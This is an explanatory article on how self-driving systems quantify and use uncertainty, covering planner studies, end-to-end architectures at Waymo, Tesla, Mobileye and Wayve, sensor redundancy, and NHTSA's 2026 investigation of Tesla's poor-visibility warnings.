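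The car's own actions can have the same effect. Suppose engineers collect errors while a cautious planner is driving, then install a planner that uses the new regions to merge into smaller gaps. Other drivers brake or swerve in ways that were rare in the earlier data, so the old errors no longer represent the new ones. Engineers can collect errors again with the new planner, but the factor calculated from them changes how the car drives, and so how others respond. A test on recorded traffic, such as the motorway footage, can't reveal this problem because the recorded drivers never react to the planner.

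### What the planner does with the uncertainty

Even well-calibrated uncertainty improves driving only if the planner responds to it sensibly. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, tested this by changing the uncertainty value given to a planner while keeping the forecast fixed. They varied the value between 0 and 1 on 12,452 samples from nuScenes and compared each plan with the one the system made when given the other vehicle's actual future motion.

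One planner gave more weight to avoiding the nearest road user as uncertainty rose. Its plans kept a greater distance from that road user but scored worse on a broader measure of driving that included keeping to the lane and reaching the destination.

Another planner was supposed to respond to uncertainty by relying less on the forecast and staying in its lane. In most conditions it did best at a middle value of about 0.5, for both safety and overall driving. The planner's formula explains much of this. With u as the uncertainty figure, it multiplies the penalties for collisions and for missing the destination by u, and the penalties for leaving the lane by 1/(1 − u). The relative weight on avoiding collisions is therefore:

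u × (1 − u)

This is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. If the forecaster correctly output no uncertainty, this planner would ignore collisions altogether, so better calibration of the forecaster can't correct the fault.

A well-designed component can, however, compensate for poor calibration in the one before it. Deglurkar and colleagues also studied a system that warns pilots about vehicles on a runway. A detector gives each object a confidence score, and a tracker uses the scores to calculate the probability that the object exists. The simplest tracker treated each score as accurate, and it failed much more often when the detector was badly calibrated. Two others used the average and variance of recent scores, and poor calibration affected them much less. Recalibrating the detector would therefore help these two trackers less.

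The driving tests evaluated single plans and did not let the car's actions affect later events. They show how a planner's response to uncertainty changes its plans, but do not measure how many collisions would result.

### When caution blocks the road

A chance constraint can leave a planner with no acceptable path. In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a chance-constrained planner with a 99% requirement in 100 simulated crossings of an intersection with one other vehicle. The planner found no solution in 14.2% of its planning cycles because uncertainty accumulated over the forecast until the required clearance was wider than the lane. When this happened, the planner repeated its last workable command. It collided in 10 trials and reached the far side in 58.

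Their own pipeline calculates the risk before planning begins. It runs a separate tracking filter for each manoeuvre the other vehicle might make, and raises the probability of the manoeuvres that best match its movements. It then forecasts a path for each manoeuvre and adds the uncertainty about the self-driving car's own position to the uncertainty about the other vehicle's. At the point of closest approach, it calculates:

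collision probability = 1 − Φ(gap / σ)

Here σ is the combined standard deviation along the line between the vehicles, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With a gap of 2 m and a σ of 1 m, the probability is 2.3%, which is above the 1% limit, so the car yields. If σ were 0.8 m, the probability would be 0.6% and the car would proceed. To yield, the car plans within the rectangular section of lane in front of the other vehicle's expected path. Finding a path inside a rectangle is simple, and the planner found one in every cycle.

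This pipeline had no collisions in 100 trials, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. A planner that ignored uncertainty collided in 36. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of accounting for uncertainty, because the simpler planner also assumed that the other vehicle would go straight, and 35 of its collisions occurred when the vehicle turned left. The safer pipeline was also slower, averaging 11.9 seconds, compared with 7.7 for the simpler planner's successful crossings.

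Xu and colleagues then removed one source of information at a time. Collisions rose to 29% with randomly assigned manoeuvres, which were wrong two-thirds of the time, and to 9% with constant-velocity forecasts. Even almost perfect position data raised them to 5%. The researchers explain that the smaller covariance made the car drive more aggressively and left too little room to brake. The position uncertainty had evidently acted as a general safety margin that compensated for braking limits the risk calculation left out.

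The pipeline also ends with something close to a hard output, because it acts only on the most likely manoeuvre. In the invented intersection example, where an oncoming car had a 0.277 chance of turning, it would plan for that car to go straight. The researchers rejected a weighted average because it can understate the danger of an unlikely manoeuvre with a high chance of collision. They rely instead on the covariance growing when the manoeuvres have similar probabilities. Applying the limit to each plausible manoeuvre, as Shah and colleagues do, would address the danger more directly but make the self-driving car yield more often.

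The team also ran the pipeline on small wheeled robots in a 3 m by 3 m test area. There were no collisions in four scenarios, including one in which the other robot's zigzag path matched none of the expected manoeuvres. A motion-capture system supplied both robots' positions. Like the simulation, the robot tests therefore did not include a camera or lidar detector that could miss or misclassify an object, as happened at Williston and Tempe.

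Another way to avoid excessive caution is to get more information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, let a simulated car send its camera image to a larger AI model in the cloud, which recognises more kinds of object but takes time to reply. Their system, SIGMA, sends a query only if the answer is likely to improve the plan. It first makes a cautious plan, with a safety margin around each uncertain obstacle. It then samples possible true positions for the obstacles, makes a plan for each, and calculates:

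expected gain = average of (cautious cost − sampled cost) / cautious cost

A plan's cost reflects how far it departs from the intended route and how much steering, braking and acceleration it needs. Suppose the cautious plan has a cost of 10. If every sampled plan also has a cost of 10, the gain is zero and the car sends no query, however uncertain its estimate of the object is. If three of four sampled plans have a cost of 6 and the other has a cost of 10, the expected gain is 0.3, or 30% of the cautious plan's cost. The car sends a query if the gain exceeds the costs of the query and the delay by a large enough margin and the reply should arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

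On a 110 m route with four unfamiliar objects, SIGMA sent two queries to the cloud and finished in 22.4 seconds. A system that queried every five seconds sent four and took 24.1 seconds, and one without the cloud took 25.9 seconds. In another test, SIGMA queried the cloud about an unfamiliar truck moving slowly ahead, overtook it and finished 26.2% sooner than with regular queries. Without the cloud, the car always failed on that route because its caution about two unfamiliar objects left the planner too little space. In random scenes with two unfamiliar objects, SIGMA's success rate was over 6% higher than the next best system's, or about two more successes in 30 runs.

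These tests favoured the cloud model, which had trained on every type of object in them. SIGMA also depends on the car recognising that an object is unfamiliar, and the onboard detector gave low confidence to only 61% of its detections of unfamiliar objects in the test images. Because SIGMA starts from a cautious plan, its formula gives high value mainly to answers that let the car drive more freely. A sampled scene that required a worse-scoring plan would lower the expected gain, making a query less likely when the answer might reveal a danger.

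## What driving systems on the road do in 2026

The planners in those experiments receive positions and probabilities that an engineer can read. Many newer cars use an end-to-end system instead. Engineers train all its components together, from sensor input to driving output, and the components exchange learned features, which are long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning.

Learned features can preserve information that a label would lose. In the invented intersection example, a learned feature could contain some evidence of the flashing indicator that the label "off" leaves out, and later layers could learn to slow the car in response.

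But nothing in this training requires the features to carry calibrated probabilities. A system trained to copy human drivers scores well if it does what they did. A careful driver slows down whether the chance of a turn is 0.3 or 0.9, so training doesn't penalize features that fail to distinguish the two. Rare hazards have little influence on training, because ignoring something that appears in one clip out of 100,000 barely changes the average score. Engineers also can't plot the calibration of a number that doesn't represent a probability.

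McAllister and colleagues favoured joint training in 2017, but wanted each component to keep intermediate outputs that people can read. Their co-author Alex Kendall later co-founded Wayve, a London company that builds end-to-end driving systems. Readable outputs help engineers find faults, but they are weaker evidence if the planner doesn't use them. A network can output a correct picture of the road that includes a pedestrian, while its planning layers, which work from the internal features, fail to account for that pedestrian.

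### How four companies build their systems

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its design in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo trains the system's components jointly, and they exchange learned features. The components also output explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout. One component merges camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. A decoder predicts how other road users will move and generates paths for the car. A separate onboard layer checks those paths.

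Tesla relies more heavily on a single network. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses only cameras, and the driver has to supervise it. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in October 2025 that one network turns camera images into driving commands and can also output a 3D map of occupied space. He argued that fixed interfaces between perception and planning lose information. His example was chickens that want to cross the road and geese that are happy to stay put, a difference that a list of detected birds would not capture.

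Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD on 21 November 2026. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has a new vision encoder, the part that interprets camera images, and that Tesla credits the encoder with a 25-fold reduction in how often a human has to step in at critical moments. Tesla has not published the underlying rate. Even a verified rate would measure average driving performance, not whether the network is uncertain when it is about to make a mistake.

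The same release shows drivers a generated view of the surrounding street and the car's intended path, as Nedelea describes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. The view is easy to read, but it can look sharp even when the camera image behind it is blurred.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, has developed two separate perception systems for driverless cars. One uses cameras, the other uses radar and lidar, and each builds its own model of the surroundings. Wayve supplies software to carmakers, who can add their own sensors and checks. Nissan announced in 2025 that its next ProPILOT system, planned for the 2027 fiscal year, would combine Wayve's software with Nissan's own perception technology, including lidar.

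These accounts describe what the components do but don't include calibration errors or negative log-likelihoods for the systems on the road, though the companies may calculate these internally. Outsiders can't tell from the accounts whether a planner receives a calibrated probability, an uncalibrated score or only a feature that correlates with uncertainty.

### Redundancy and separate checks

Redundancy limits the damage from an error even when the component that made it reports high confidence, a case where uncertainty propagation fails. Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent and either channel can trigger braking, the car misses one obstacle in a million.

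Letting either channel brake the car on its own increases false alarms, since either can cause one. Requiring both channels to agree, as the Tesla at Williston did, reduces false alarms, but the car then misses nearly two obstacles in 1,000. A second sensor therefore protects against missed obstacles only if it can trigger braking by itself.

Multiplying the error rates is also misleading if the channels fail in the same conditions. Suppose 1% of obstacles appear in thick fog, where each channel misses one in 10, and each misses one in 10,000 otherwise. Each channel has an overall miss rate of about 0.0011, so multiplying suggests that both miss about 1.2 obstacles in a million. The actual rate is:

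0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001

That is 100 in a million, about 80 times as many. Using different types of sensor reduces this problem because they have different weaknesses, but channels can also share training data, software or a power supply.

Separate systems can vote on whether to brake, since that is a yes-or-no decision, but voting on a path is harder. In Mobileye's design, a primary system proposes a plan, a guardian checks whether it is acceptable, and a fallback system supplies another plan if the guardian rejects it. The car gets a bad plan only if at least two parts err together, because the guardian rejects a bad primary plan and the fallback replaces a good plan that the guardian rejected by mistake. If each part errs independently one time in 1,000, this happens at most about three times in a million.

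A checker can use explicit rules even when the planner is a neural network. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Mobileye researchers published in 2017, includes a minimum distance behind another car:

distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the following car's speed, w is the leading car's speed and ρ is the response time. The following car may accelerate at up to a before responding and then brakes at b or harder, while the leading car brakes no harder than B. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 29 m.

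The checker applies an exact rule to estimated inputs. If perception puts the leading car 31 m away when it is 26 m away, the checker approves a gap that is too small. A checker with its own sensors might catch the error. Alternatively, engineers could subtract a margin from the estimated distance based on its uncertainty, which would combine redundancy with uncertainty propagation.

### Putting uncertainty into an end-to-end system

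*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), by Michelmore, Gal and colleagues, was an early attempt to use Bayesian deep learning for the whole driving task. It used the CARLA driving simulator to test networks that turn a camera image into a steering command, and compared three ways of approximating uncertain weights, including dropout. Sampling the weights gives several steering angles for the same image, and a wide spread can serve as a warning.

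They also estimated the probability that a controller would keep the car safe throughout a scenario, by running simulated drives with sampled weights and counting the safe ones. A standard bound gives the number of drives n needed for an estimate within ε of the true probability, with a chance δ of being wrong:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 drives are enough, but this guarantee doesn't extend to roads that differ from the simulated scenario. Spread in the steering angle is also ambiguous, because if a car could pass an obstacle on either side, half the samples might steer left and half right even though the network has recognised the obstacle.

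*SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calculates uncertainty at an intermediate stage. The camera-only system builds a top-down map of the road and estimates the class of every pixel, such as road or lane line. For each class, it outputs an average score and a standard deviation, using a method from Kendall and Gal (2017). It then samples the scores repeatedly, turns each sample into probabilities and averages those probabilities.

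This averaging makes predictions for noisy pixels less certain. Suppose there are only two classes, "drivable" and "not drivable", and "drivable" scores 2 points higher. Without noise, the probability of "drivable" is 0.88. If the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 3, the average probability falls to about 0.72.

With p as the total probability of the drivable classes, the system calculates an entropy H, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches 1 when p is 0.5. Each pixel then receives a safety score:

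safety score = p × (1 − H) + 0.5 × H

A pixel with p = 0.99 scores 0.95, one with p = 0.9 scores 0.71 and one with p = 0.6 scores 0.50. The planner generates several candidate paths and rates each by its lowest-scoring pixel, so a long stretch of clear road can't make up for one doubtful patch. It discards paths that cross pixels classed as non-drivable.

The entropy step doesn't change how the candidates rank against each other, because the safety score always rises with p. It does change how far apart their ratings are, which matters because the planner combines those ratings with its own preferences. It also raises the score toward 0.5 for pixels that are probably not drivable, so a pixel with p = 0.1 scores 0.29.

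Avoiding uncertain areas could lead the car out of its lane. Ryu and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for leaving the lane centre at moments when the human driver had followed it. They tested the parts separately on difficult and safety-critical scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving. Its overall score, out of 100, covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, among other things:

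| System | Score |
|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, an earlier system with cameras and lidar | 66.24 |
| New camera encoder with DiffusionDrive's planner | 59.70 |
| With the map, without uncertainty | 66.55 |
| With the map and lane penalty, without uncertainty | 67.78 |
| With the map and uncertainty | 69.19 |
| Full SUPER-AD system | 69.74 |

The map gives the largest improvement, 6.9 points. Uncertainty adds 2.6 points without the lane penalty and 2.0 with it. The results have no margins of error, so differences of this size could partly reflect chance variation between training runs. The full system also had a slightly lower progress score than the version with only the map, 83.3 against 85.0.

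The score also depended on the form of the uncertainty. With uncertain boundary lines instead of a pixel map, it was 59.02, slightly below that of the encoder alone. On the full test set, SUPER-AD scored 84.26 and DiffusionDrive 83.96, a small lead that fits the idea that uncertainty is most useful in difficult scenes. The human drivers scored about 90 on both sets.

The other road users in NAVSIM don't react to the car, so these results don't show how the system would perform in traffic. SUPER-AD also estimates only aleatoric uncertainty, and Ryu and colleagues leave model uncertainty to future work. Even so, SUPER-AD shows that a jointly trained system can carry uncertainty through to planning if engineers add an output for it and make the planner use it.

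### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

The most detailed public evidence about how systems on the road handle uncertainty concerns a Tesla feature called degradation detection. It is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view, and warn the driver. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar. The feature measures uncertainty about the whole scene rather than about any one object.

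On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD, opened in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

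When software loses track of a vehicle, it can keep the vehicle in its forecast with a growing covariance, and the planner can slow down. If the software never detected the vehicle, it has to identify that its view is poor.

Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. In its notice opening the second stage, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated version and added six recent incidents for analysis. The second stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

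Nine crashes are too few to estimate how often the feature fails, and the count may be incomplete. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The investigation also covers only cases that ended in a crash, so it doesn't show how often the system detected poor visibility in time.

Tesla has also tried to improve the camera data itself. In April 2025 it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates degradation from glare. If this works, it reduces aleatoric uncertainty in the camera data, but it can't recover light that dust or fog has blocked. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

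In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks how the system identifies poor visibility, for example through confidence scores, and which confidence threshold triggers each alert. These questions don't establish that Tesla uses a calibrated probability, or even a single confidence score. The agency also requests counts of correct detections, missed cases and false alarms, which would show how well the chosen threshold works, and internal material related to a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The document's title suggests a comparison with the older sensors, but the letter doesn't describe its contents.

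In much of the letter, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, decide whether to stay engaged, alert the driver and disengage. Delays in these steps can leave the driver too little time to react. For example, a car travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s) might approach a cloud of dust that hides a stationary vehicle 200 m ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 60 m to stop, so it has to start braking within 4.8 seconds. If the system takes three seconds to recognise the dust and another second to sound an alert, the driver has 0.8 seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake.

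If the software also starts slowing the car at 2 m/s² as soon as it recognises the dust, the driver has 1.8 seconds after the alert. The same information therefore has to reach the planner and the driver. The planner can respond to a small probability by slowing the car, but the driver needs a clear signal early enough to act on it. NHTSA asks separately about any braking or deceleration at or before disengagement.

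An early warning requires a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. Suppose visibility is poor during 1% of driving minutes, and a detector gives an alert in 95% of those minutes and in 2% of the clear ones. Only 32% of its alerts are then correct:

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.32

Drivers may stop responding to alerts if two in three are false. That may be one reason to make an alert less intrusive, but a less intrusive alert is also easier to miss. According to the letter, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested their effect on drivers.

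Drivers also interpret warnings based on what they believe the car can do. The letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which was a reply to a claim that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes this has less reason to watch the road when visibility worsens, and will take longer to respond when an alert finally appears.

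Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. News coverage up to early December shows no sign of an answer, a recall or an end to the investigation, though Tesla may have replied privately. TTNews reported in March that the upgrade could provide the basis for a recall. The public may learn little from any reply, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that when the agency sent Tesla 21 questions about another vehicle, the Cybercab, the public version of the answer contained no information.

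Tesla put its first few Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that they lack a permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal and accelerator. If glare or dust obscures the cameras' view, there is no driver to warn and a passenger can't take over in the usual way, so the software has to slow down or stop the car itself.
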